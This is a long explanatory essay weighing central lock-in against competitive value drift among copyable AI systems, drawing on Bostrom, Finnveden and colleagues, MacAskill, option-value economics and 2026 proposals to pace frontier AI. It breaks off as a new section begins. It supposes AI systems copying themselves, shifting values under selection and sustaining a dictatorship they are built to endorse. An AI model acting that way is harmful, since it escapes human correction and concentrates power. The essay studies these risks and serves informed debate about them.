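# Central Lock-In or Competitive Value Drift: Which Is Harder to Undo?

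## What are the two sides afraid of?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are software, so anyone who has one can copy it, alter it and run many versions at once. Companies and governments already compete to build the most capable systems. Researchers, officials and the companies disagree about whether anyone should restrain that competition. Part of the disagreement is about which mistake people could still correct later, restraining it wrongly or wrongly letting it continue.

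*Coordination advocates* want joint, enforced limits on competition, copying or self-modification among AI systems. Without such limits, they fear *evolutionary value drift*, in which powerful agents come to hold different values because some values compete better than others, without anyone choosing the change. *Decentralists* prefer many independent centres of power and object to suppressing competition among AI developers or agents. They fear *central lock-in*, in which a single authority, or the single set of values it enforces, is unlikely ever to be displaced. Both groups say they want to keep the future open, but they favour opposite policies for doing so.

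### How selection could change values

The fear of drift starts from *selection*, the spread of variants that copy themselves, or that people copy, more than their rivals. Selection happens when members of a population differ, their copies inherit the differences, and some differences lead to more copies. It is slow in animals and plants. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it could be very fast among digital minds, because a copy takes almost no time to make and doesn't need years to grow up. He was thinking mainly of "uploads", working digital copies of human brains, whose numbers he thought could double within days. He added that artificial intelligences could also reproduce almost instantly.

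Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 99 of every 100 agents spend part of their earnings on things they enjoy for their own sake, while the other spends everything on running more copies of itself. In each round of copying, this driven type multiplies 1.1 times as fast as the rest. After *t* rounds, the ratio of driven agents to the rest is (1/99) × 1.1^*t*. Driven agents are a majority by round 49 and more than 99 per cent of the population by round 97. Forty-nine rounds take about 1,200 years with human generations of 25 years, but only seven weeks at one round a day.

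Agents in this example never change their values, and every copy keeps the values of its original. Only the mix of agents changes, and with it the values of whoever holds most of the resources. The early majority may well dislike where things are heading. The result depends entirely on the assumed advantage. If enjoying things did not slow an agent's growth, the mix would stay the same.

Perfect copying would not rule the process out. Bostrom accepted that error-correcting codes could make copying errors negligible. New differences would still arise when agents combine modules from different sources, add capacities or learn, and a starting population would already contain some members keen to multiply. Developers also alter systems on purpose. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that digital minds under competition might become better at their jobs by acquiring more focus,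 more joy in work, or more fear of underperforming. A buyer who wants a better worker would also get the new motive. The systems don't need to copy themselves either, because a company can run more instances of whichever model earns the most.

Bostrom described a complex future economy in which agents hand over one mental function after another to specialized modules until no conscious being remains to benefit from the wealth. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious, but humour, love, art and games disappear because they are unprofitable. He called the general danger "the gradual elimination of all forms of being that we care about". He thought it would be a disaster even if agents with richer lives survived but held a shrinking share of the world's resources, because others would use up what those agents might have put to better purposes.

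Bostrom wanted to weaken the assumption that evolution tends towards good outcomes, and did not claim that any of this will happen. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one where competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. This definition leaves open how bad that future would be, and Assadi, too, is careful, holding only that the loss could plausibly be great enough to rank beside human extinction as a permanent failure.

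### Why the limits would have to reach everyone

The proposed limits apply to copying, self-modification, or the pace of development. For copying, Bostrom discussed taxing the kinds of agent that crowd out what people value, subsidizing the rest, and banning the most dangerous kinds. Rules on self-modification would restrict the use of AI systems to build their successors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a modest rule of this sort on 30 November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Limits on pace would slow the whole field, for instance by making developers pass a safety test before each new step.

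Anyone who keeps such a limit alone loses ground to competitors. Bostrom wants global control because he thinks a country that restrained selection at home would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would start again among countries. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, reported in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that a safety pause in September had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

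An agreement among most developers doesn't remove this pressure and may increase it, because a developer outside the agreement gains more as more of its rivals hold back. Enforcement therefore seems to require power over every serious competitor, including states that no one currently has authority over. Training a frontier model takes a vast data centre, so a limit on the pace of development might apply to only a few companies and governments, but a limit on copying would have to cover anyone who can download and run a model, which would require far more intrusive power.

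### The fear of a permanent authority

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, states the decentralist fear in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026): "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence." He includes a well-meaning AI among the parties, and he doubts that a central power would later give up its power. Revolutions often end in authoritarian regimes, and in the same way "we may not be able to get to a decentralized future via centralized means". He grants that the risks from AI are real, but notes that many of the Soviet spies of the McCarthy period were real too, as were the terrorist organizations that the US National Security Agency was pursuing when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. In hindsight, he argues, those threats did not justify the loss of freedom.

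Barak does not trust an unregulated race to keep power dispersed, either. He thinks power could concentrate by default, with or without a regulator, because capability grows with computing power, data and electricity. He worries that the few parties able to afford the largest systems could capture all the value those systems produce.

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, have more confidence in competition. They argue that markets under democratic government are the best way to run even the far future, and that writers on the long term overestimate the danger of small errors becoming permanent. They draw an analogy with Marx, who identified real forces in early industrial society, such as downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, but was wrong about the outcome because markets and elections adjusted in ways he had not foreseen. They also warn that radical new institutions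 may sound liberal in the abstract but turn illiberal in practice. The analogy with Marx is weak in one respect, as they partly concede. The voters who corrected industrial capitalism could not copy themselves, and Goldstein and Salib accept that easily reproduced AI voters could break a democracy that did not adapt.

The two camps' fears overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Bostrom argues for most of his paper that only a single global order could control evolution, but closes by warning that "an oppressive regime could become global and permanent". Assadi takes the loss of values to competition seriously, but also writes that moving towards a global government "increases the risk of global tyranny". Both take the decentralists' fear seriously and disagree with them mainly about which danger is more likely and what would guard against it.

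### Coordination and centralization

Much of the disagreement depends on what people take "coordination" to mean. Parties coordinate when they adjust their conduct to one another under shared rules, and centralize when one body gains the power to decide for all of them. A treaty among rivals is coordination because each signatory keeps its own army, courts and laboratories, and can withdraw. Assadi adapts Max Weber's definition of the state to define a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate force throughout the world. Assadi treats agreement among many parties as a separate way to restrain competition, and suggests that promoting such agreements may be the more promising course.

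In the 1970s, fishers in the Turkish town of Alanya limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves, with no outside power. But fishers can see each other's boats, and AI developers have no similar view of each other's work. Altman and Brockman complain in the OpenAI statement that they make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep comparable standards. Whether rivals can restrain AI by agreement may depend on whether they can find another way to observe each other.

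Bostrom's term *singleton* applies on both sides of the distinction. He defined it as a world order with "only one independent decision-making power" at the highest level. A world dictatorship and a democratic world government are both singletons, but the term also covers an overwhelmingly powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. He thought a singleton could be a minimal structure that hardly disturbs anyone's life. An ordinary treaty is not a singleton as long as its members can still act on their own, but it becomes one if it grows so stable that they no longer can, even if nobody has founded a world state.

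The boundary is blurred in practice. Assadi cannot say whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 to 1789, and a worldwide confederation would raise the same doubt. The International Atomic Energy Agency is easier to classify. It helps countries with civilian nuclear power, withholds that help from those it finds to be seeking weapons illegally, and cannot use force against either. Assadi argues that if bodies of this kind ever gained the means to enforce their decisions directly, they would become a world government. A decentralist can therefore accept a particular treaty and still ask what would stop it from turning into one. An advocate who replies that it is only a treaty still has to explain how it would keep a member that wants to leave.

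### The proposals of 2026

In 2026 this philosophical question became a practical one. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, though it did not ask for an immediate one. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He urged companies to slow down because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards and governance, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Altman agreed within hours, and on 29 September the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Eleven weeks after the essay, Axios still found no new laws and no real enforcement, in an article that Ya Libnan reposted as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

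On 30 November Amodei published a second part, arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Axios reports that his suggestions to Congress include independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the labs, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next, and government authority to block training or releases. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

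Altman and Brockman answered the same day by proposing evolving limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. They too share concerns with both sides, since the OpenAI statement also credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

None of this is evidence that selection has begun to change what AI systems value. The signatories and executives worry mainly that people will lose control of very capable systems. Their proposals are relevant to the older dispute because they say competition stops each of them from slowing down alone, and because an agency that can forbid a training run has the kind of power decentralists distrust.

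Opposition came quickly, and only some of it was decentralist. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which large labs can absorb the fixed costs of the rules and start-ups cannot. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also celebrated his country's lead in the same speech, which does not suggest that he wants power dispersed. China had already called the idea of pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

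The two governments are nevertheless talking. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they agreed in September to hold regular exchanges. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later he said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This coordination is limited and leaves each government free to set its own pace. A US statute of the kind Amodei wants would bind American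 labs but not Chinese ones. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. To bind labs in both countries, such a pact would need a way to check what happens inside data centres in each, and a way to deal with a government that refuses.

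## What makes a social change irreversible?

People might fail to undo a social change because undoing it is impossible, because it would take too much effort or sacrifice, or because whoever has the power to undo it prefers things as they are. A decentralist who says nobody could remove a world authority may therefore have a different obstacle in mind from a coordination advocate who says nobody could reverse evolutionary value drift.

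A social change can reasonably be called irreversible even if undoing it is not strictly impossible. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that physics allows almost anything, even a quantum fluctuation that puts an extinct humanity back together atom by atom. If irreversibility required strict impossibility, extinction itself would be reversible. In her more realistic example, a totalitarian government takes over the world and will very probably last as long as humanity does, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that someone will overthrow it. She still counts the takeover as a catastrophe, because it moves so much probability from far better futures to far worse ones. According to Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the philosopher Toby Ord likewise includes cases with "some remote chance of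 recovery" among the events that destroy humanity's potential.

The spread of farming shows how a change can last because reversing it would do harm. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over territory, as Assadi recounts, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. A valley full of farmers could not easily go back to foraging, because it would not have fed them all. A village that tried it alone would also have risked losing its land to neighbours who kept farming. An agreement among all the villages could have removed the threat from neighbours, but not the hunger. Much of what makes it hard for an AI developer to slow down alone resembles the threat from neighbours.

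Sometimes the people in charge could easily reverse a change but never do. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the term "lock-in" obscures these cases, because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. A dictator with full control of a country's AI systems could change its laws tomorrow, but if he never wants to, his subjects are no better off than if he couldn't. The distinction between being unable and being unwilling to change may also be unclear. MacAskill imagines religious zealots who alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their faith, and it is hard to say whether they could still change their views.

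### Lock-in without a ruler

Ord described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilization's future are "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) avoids this wording because it doesn't specify who is supposed to be able to make the change. An AI system built to dislike a certain reform might be physically able to carry it out, but it is unclear whether that counts as having the option.

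They define lock-in by probability instead. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, because far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial chance. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours, so lock-in can happen without the people inside it knowing. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", AI makes a dictatorship permanent, but a resistance movement goes on hoping long afterwards, which is reasonable given its evidence.

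*Global value lock-in* applies the same idea to what powerful actors want. Before it, many different values might have prevailed. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt a value from outside it. Finnveden and colleagues reserve the term for cases that last at least millions of years, so a cruel regime that fell after three centuries would not qualify.

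The definition does not require a central authority. One of the paper's examples of lock-in is a future in which independent groups leave to colonize space in different directions, until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. Some decentralists might welcome that outcome, but it would remove an option as firmly as a world government could.

Competitive value drift can also end in lock-in. Past technological revolutions kept changing which practices were advantageous. Farming societies replaced hunter-gatherers, for example, and the industrial revolution then transformed those farming societies. Assadi suggests that if technology eventually stopped changing, whatever competed best at that point might stay dominant indefinitely. Powerful agents would then hold only the values that win under those fixed conditions, which would be global value lock-in even though nobody had chosen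 it.

Drift that never settles is harder to classify. If conditions keep changing, nobody can predict what powerful agents will value in a million years, so their values as a whole are not locked in. But one value, such as concern for the suffering of others, might have disappeared with almost no prospect of return. The definition applies to one feature at a time, so the absence of that concern would be locked in even while other values kept changing.

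Values might also stabilize without a ruler or a winner. Finnveden and colleagues think this is plausible if technology has matured, people no longer die of old age, and developers can cheaply and reliably give AI systems any goal. They add the condition that systems with different final goals are equally good at gaining resources and power. No value would then give its holders much of an advantage, so selection would have little effect on which values persist.

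MacAskill considers this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he says that "notable" and "significantly" have no exact thresholds. In his view, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, in which early events foreseeably shape what comes much later. For example, if the United States or China dominated the world after building superintelligence, its government might later change dramatically, but which country had won could still matter a great deal.

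Finnveden and colleagues admit a more serious weakness in their definition. It does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze someone's current best guess about the good society from the settled views of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to changing its mind. Both are very unlikely to change, so anyone comparing central lock-in with competitive value drift needs another way to tell them apart.

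### Permanence, harm and repair

A change can also be terrible without being permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century who live in unrelieved torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss could be as great as from human extinction, although nothing remains to be reversed. She calls the case unrealistic, but it shows why the harm done while a bad state lasts has to be counted separately from its duration.

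Permanence can also be welcome. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to secure some basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be needed to keep bad values from ever becoming locked in. They think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Coordination advocates could describe their enforced limits this way, though decentralists would ask who makes sure the votes still count.

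Stopping a harmful process does not restore what it has already destroyed. In the invented population described earlier, the share of driven agents passed 99 per cent after 97 rounds of copying. A complete ban on copying at that point would stop their share from growing but would not reduce it. Assadi argues more generally that if competition has changed what actors value, a later generation that gains control of its future will choose by the changed values.

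Overthrowing a central power may also fail to restore the beliefs, languages or people it destroyed. Pope Innocent III launched the Albigensian Crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and it lasted from 1209 to 1229. MacAskill puts the number of Cathars killed at about 200,000. The end of the crusade did not bring the sect back, and by 1350 it had disappeared from Europe. Restoring what was lost requires a surviving copy or memory of it, and someone with the power and the wish to bring it back.

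### Three kinds of dystopia

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes an *unrecoverable dystopia* as a civilization that survives but stays trapped in "a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord classifies such worlds by how many of the people living in them want them, which makes the wish to bring something back central to his classification.

In an *enforced* dystopia, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an *undesired* dystopia, nobody wants the arrangement but nobody can escape it alone. An entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anybody who breaks either rule. They all hate the system, but whoever stops first will die. In a *desired*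 dystopia, most inhabitants support the arrangement but are mistaken about how good it is. Ord's examples include a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion and one that never recognizes some important injustice.

Central lock-in most resembles an enforced dystopia, while drift, at least early on, most resembles an undesired one. Either could later become a desired dystopia. MacAskill expects the population of a dictatorship after the arrival of human-level AI to endorse its leader, because most of that population would be AI systems designed to do so. Such a regime would not need to spy on its citizens if it were certain they would never rebel. Under drift, approval can grow without anyone arranging it, because agents who dislike the direction of change lose ground and agents whose values suit it hold a growing share of the world.

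The more people approve of a dystopia, the fewer try to escape it. In Alexander's example, a credible promise not to punish the first person to stop would free everyone at once. The victims of an enforced dystopia need the power to end it as well as agreement that it should end. A desired dystopia is the hardest to recover from, whether it came from central lock-in or competitive value drift, because hardly anyone wants to leave.

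One objection to calling a world dystopian when its inhabitants like it is that the judgement requires an outside standard, and people disagree about standards. According to the EA Forum entry, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, could consider a world dystopian even if it permanently gave everyone the most comfortable lives of today, because so much more happiness had been possible. Whether a society has recovered therefore depends partly on whose idea of an acceptable world one uses.

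### The recovery rate

John Adams, later the second US president, wrote in 1787 that if Americans set up their institutions wrongly they would "never be able to return, unless it be by accident". Assadi quotes the remark as evidence of how long early choices can last. Adams's exception for accidents also raises the question of how often they happen.

The *recovery rate* is the chance per unit of time that a bad state gives way to an acceptable one. If the yearly chance, *h*, stays the same however long the state has lasted, the chance of still being stuck after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. At *h* = 1%, a rate invented for illustration, half of all such states would end within about 69 years, and fewer than 1% would last 500 years.

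| Yearly chance of recovery | Half-life | Still stuck after 500 years | Still stuck after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 0.7% | practically none |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 61% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 95% | 37% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is enormous for people living under a bad regime, but it matters much less to the state of the world in a million years, because at any of these rates practically every such regime would have ended by then. For a bad state to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, *h* would have to average about one in ten million a year. The very long run therefore depends on whether the recovery rate stays meaningfully above zero or falls towards it.

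Greaves gives the example of a nearly permanent dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of ever being overthrown. A regime with a constant 1 per cent chance of overthrow each year would face that much risk in its first year alone. The dictatorship in her example must therefore start with a far lower yearly risk or reduce it over time, perhaps by reaching what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", where the regime uses each period of secure power to secure a longer one.

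A steady recovery rate would eventually undo good changes as well as bad ones. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney discusses "exogenous nullifying events", later events that cancel the lasting difference someone hoped to make. Finnveden and colleagues apply similar reasoning to how a society enters a stable state. If it has a fixed yearly chance of entering one, it should eventually do so, and if the state is absorbing, meaning that no society ever leaves it, it will stay there. An open society with no protection against bad lock-in may therefore stay open only for a time.

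Estimating *h* from history is difficult. A coup that replaces one dictator with another ends a regime without any recovery, so records of how long regimes last can make escape look easier than it is. Constant upheaval in the past also doesn't guarantee more of it. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. A past recovery rate is a guide to the future only if the causes of past recoveries still operate. Under a central authority, this means that rulers can still lose power or change their minds. Under drift, it means that someone who still holds the lost values, or would want them back, keeps enough power to restore them.

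## Does option value favour either side?

Both camps say they want to keep options open, and economists have worked out when doing so is worthwhile. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Two papers showed that it can justify postponing a project that looks profitable today. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or let loggers clear it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered whether to destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. The planners in each case did not yet know how much people would later value the trees, and felling them was practically irreversible.

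### When waiting pays

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A town can sell its forest's timber for 50 today or for 45 in ten years. If the forest is still standing in ten years, it is equally likely to be worth 80 or nothing to the residents, and the town will know which by then.

A town can sell its timber today for 50, or wait until it learns what the standing forest is worth. If the forest proves to be worth 80, the town keeps it, and otherwise it sells the timber for 45. These outcomes average 62.5, so waiting beats selling today by 12.5, even though the timber loses value in the meantime. A planner who compares only the forest's average value of 40 with today's timber price would sell now, because that comparison leaves out the town's option to decide later.

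The gain comes entirely from learning. If the town learned nothing while it waited, it would still choose a sale at 45 over an average of 40. Learning raises the value of waiting from 45 to 62.5, and economists call the difference of 17.5 the *quasi-option value*. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The quasi-option value does not depend on any dislike of risk, because 62.5 is a plain average. Henry proved more generally that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. People seem to grasp this intuitively. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), subjects who expected more information before a later choice tended to start with a less irreversible position.

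Waiting is not always right, though. The town gains only if what it learns could change its decision, and if the expected benefit of that change exceeds the cost of delay. If the timber were worth more than 75 today, and still lost 5 by waiting, the town should sell at once. If nobody would ever find out what the forest is worth, waiting would only lose the town 5. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the EA Forum, adds that delaying an action sometimes makes it ineffective. A limit on copying AI systems, for instance, would be much harder to enforce once millions of people had downloaded them.

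### When both choices may be permanent

The theory supports waiting because the town can fell the forest later but cannot restore it once it is gone. Each side in the AI dispute compares the other's policy to felling the forest. Decentralists say that governments can always add limits to an open competition but may never be able to remove an authority that controls everyone's AI. Advocates of coordination say that governments can lift limits once they know more, but that nobody can call back a population of agents that has multiplied and changed. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports either side if its premise is accepted, but doesn't establish which premise is right.

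Two papers on technology policy start from the coordination advocate's premise. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research as irreversible because "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to." Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that decides how far to scale up a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful. The company learns by scaling up and by letting time pass, but it can never scale back down. They prove that society gets the best worst-case guarantee from a cap on how much the company may add in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. This holds whatever private information the company has and however far its interests differ from society's. The regulator would have no reason to abandon the cap later, so the policy does not depend on a promise to keep it.

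The model assumes that the regulator wants what society wants at every date and that the power to impose a cap never becomes hard to take away. These assumptions in effect set the chance of an abusive authority at zero. The result looks like strong support for limits on the pace of AI development, but the model cannot be used to weigh the danger of such an authority against drift.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a similar stand-off in environmental policy in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Judge Richard Posner had defended early cuts in greenhouse gases as the purchase of an option, because emissions build up in the atmosphere and early cuts would make it cheaper to slow warming later. Other writers used uncertainty and irreversibility to argue for spending less, because nobody can recover money sunk in equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. Sunstein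 concludes that "everything depends on the likelihood and magnitude of the losses on all sides." He thinks the losses from climate change justify the investment, but he had to judge their size to reach that view, because option value alone could not settle the question.

Courts have faced this problem too. Some US appeals courts used to presume that they should halt projects that had gone ahead without a proper environmental study, unless halting them would itself do irreparable harm. For example, if crews needed a logging road to remove diseased trees, closing it could let the infection spread through national forests.

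A general policy of caution does not resolve the difficulty. Sunstein argues elsewhere that precaution against every risk is "paralyzing", because it forbids all possible steps, including doing nothing. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) he describes a more workable principle of paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. That suits a forest, which stays much the same if people leave it alone, but a competition among AI developers keeps changing. Leaving it alone allows any selection to continue, and freezing it seems to require power over every serious competitor, which is what decentralists fear.

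People may not learn more just by waiting, either. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of development as time passed, whether or not they developed anything. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for waiting can disappear if people learn only by making the irreversible commitment, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. AI may be partly like this. Small, supervised populations of agents could show how quickly selection changes their values, but perhaps not what happens when billions of agents compete for real resources. Nobody can observe how a world authority treats its critics until there is one. Governments may therefore learn mostly about the risks of whichever policy they adopt.

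### A rule for comparing the errors

If either policy could do permanent harm, a comparison has to include the chance of each error and the chance of recovering from it. Let *p* be the chance that competition without limits erodes values people would want to keep, and *q* the chance that an authority created to enforce limits turns abusive. Let *r_D* and *r_L* be the chances of recovering from drift and from central lock-in. If the two permanent losses are equally bad and each counts as 1, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *r_D*) without limits and *q*(1 − *r_L*) with them, and the policy with the smaller expected loss is better.

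With the invented values *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.1 and *r_L* = 0.1, competition is three times as likely to go wrong as the authority, but people rarely recover from an abusive authority. The expected loss with limits is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the chance of recovering from drift is *r_D* = 0.5, the expected loss without limits is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and limits look better. If *r_D* = 0.8, that loss falls to 0.06, and limits look worse. The two losses are equal when *r_D* = 0.7, or in general when *r_D* = 1 − *q*(1 − *r_L*)/*p*.

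Someone could therefore agree that competition is by far the more likely danger and still oppose limits, if they thought people would usually repair the damage. Nobody has measured any of the four quantities, so the rule cannot settle the question, but it can help two people find out which estimate they disagree about.

The time horizon also matters, because *r_D* and *r_L* are the chances of recovering by a given date. A 70 per cent chance over a century means a steady recovery rate of about 1.2 per cent a year, and a 10 per cent chance means about 0.1 per cent. At those rates the two policies do equally well over a century. After a thousand years any drift would almost certainly have ended, but an authority that had turned abusive would still have a 35 per cent chance of being in place. A longer horizon therefore favours risking the error with the faster recovery rate, provided the rates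 hold steady.

Dropping the assumption of equal losses can reverse the result. With *r_D* = 0.8, limits would look better if permanent drift were more than one and a half times as bad as permanent abuse. Sunstein's work raises a deeper doubt about measuring both losses on one scale. He thinks some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are qualitatively distinct, so nothing else can replace what is gone. He says people still make trade-offs among such things, but should recognize what they are giving up. The disappearance of art and the end of political freedom may both be losses of this kind, and two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about which was worse.

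Limits might also fail to stop drift. Suppose *r_D* = 0.5 and the limits remove only half the risk. The expected loss with limits is then roughly 0.09 + 0.075 = 0.165, which is more than the 0.15 expected without them. The limits would have to remove more than 60 per cent of the risk to lower the expected loss. But if Barak is right that power could concentrate without any regulator, some risk of an abusive authority exists with or without limits and belongs in both figures.

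The rule also counts a bad state as harmless if people eventually leave it. If a temporary bad state instead does a fifth as much harm as a permanent one, then with *r_D* = 0.8 the expected loss rises from 0.06 to 0.108 without limits and from 0.09 to 0.092 with them. Limits now look better because drift is the more likely error and usually ends in recovery, so counting temporary harm adds far more to the loss without limits.

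### Who would use the option?

An option has value only if somebody will be able and willing to use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that many staged decisions are not options in the economists' sense. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible losses, and a meaningful decision still to make. The town in the forest example meets these conditions and will presumably want much the same things in ten years, but neither side in the AI dispute can take that for granted.

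The EA Forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes a similar point against a popular argument for preventing human extinction. According to that argument, survival keeps open the option of ending civilization later if its future looks bad enough. The post replies that in the worst futures nobody would be in a position to make that decision well. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm in the long-run future to come from indifferent or malicious agents, and such agents would make worse decisions than people today. It also quotes Lukas Gloor's observation that if thoughtful altruists who are willing to change course control the future, they will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes.

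Gloor objects to one argument about extinction but does not dismiss option value altogether, partly because later generations will know more. The objection also applies to the dispute about AI, because both central lock-in and competitive value drift can change who makes the later decision.

Suppose a central authority limits AI development and promises to lift the limits when it is safe. It could do so easily because it needs nobody's agreement. Whether it would want to depends on who runs it and what they think they would lose. If the authority has turned abusive, its rulers have little reason to use the option, and the subjects who would use it lack the power. Well-meaning officials may also be slow to let go. Sunstein cites an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about people's deep-rooted reluctance to tear down projects they have built. Breyer was writing about construction,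 but a large enforcement agency could be just as hard for its staff to give up.

In a competing population, by contrast, most members may at first want to stop the drift, but they can only do so together. By the time they have an agreement to vote on, the voters may have changed. Suppose the majority in the invented population described earlier spent ten weeks, or 70 rounds of copying, studying the problem before voting on whether to ban copying. Driven agents would by then make up about 89 per cent of the population. A ban would still be formally possible, but the original majority would no longer have enough votes to pass it.

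Changed values are difficult for option theory because it usually offers no reason to distrust them. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful reason to conserve natural assets, since later generations may want them and can still use them up if they don't. By this reasoning, a town whose residents have stopped caring about forests has learned that it should sell the timber. But if the residents who cared were outnumbered by faster-growing households that did not, a vote to sell would reflect population growth and be poor evidence that the forest was not worth keeping. Decentralists can make the same complaint about a population that has learned its opinions from a ruler's AI systems. In either case, later approval counts as a benefit of waiting only if experience and argument produced it.

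Another commenter on the EA Forum post trusts the option value argument mainly when they will hold the options themselves, and even then worries about becoming selfish or corrupt. Anyone who similarly distrusts all later decision-makers has a reason to settle the future now according to present values, which is a form of lock-in.

Giving up flexibility can be sensible on a smaller scale, and Sunstein calls the benefit "precommitment value". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to choose badly once he heard the Sirens, and a constitution similarly restrains later majorities. Both sides of the AI dispute want some such restraint. Coordination advocates would remove developers' option to copy and modify agents freely, and many decentralists would like to remove everyone's option to found a supreme authority. Sunstein warns that a commitment against one danger may create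 another danger that seems to require its own commitment. A permanent ban on supreme authorities might rule out the only body able to stop selection among AI agents, and a permanent ban on free copying would need a permanent enforcer.

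## How could a central authority become impossible to remove?

Rulers have tried to lock in the future permanently, but none has succeeded. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every god except Aten, tried to erase other gods' names, and put up monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, Egyptians gradually returned to their old religion and demolished many of the monuments. Decentralists who fear a permanent enforcer of limits on AI need to explain why it would last when Akhenaten's changes did not.

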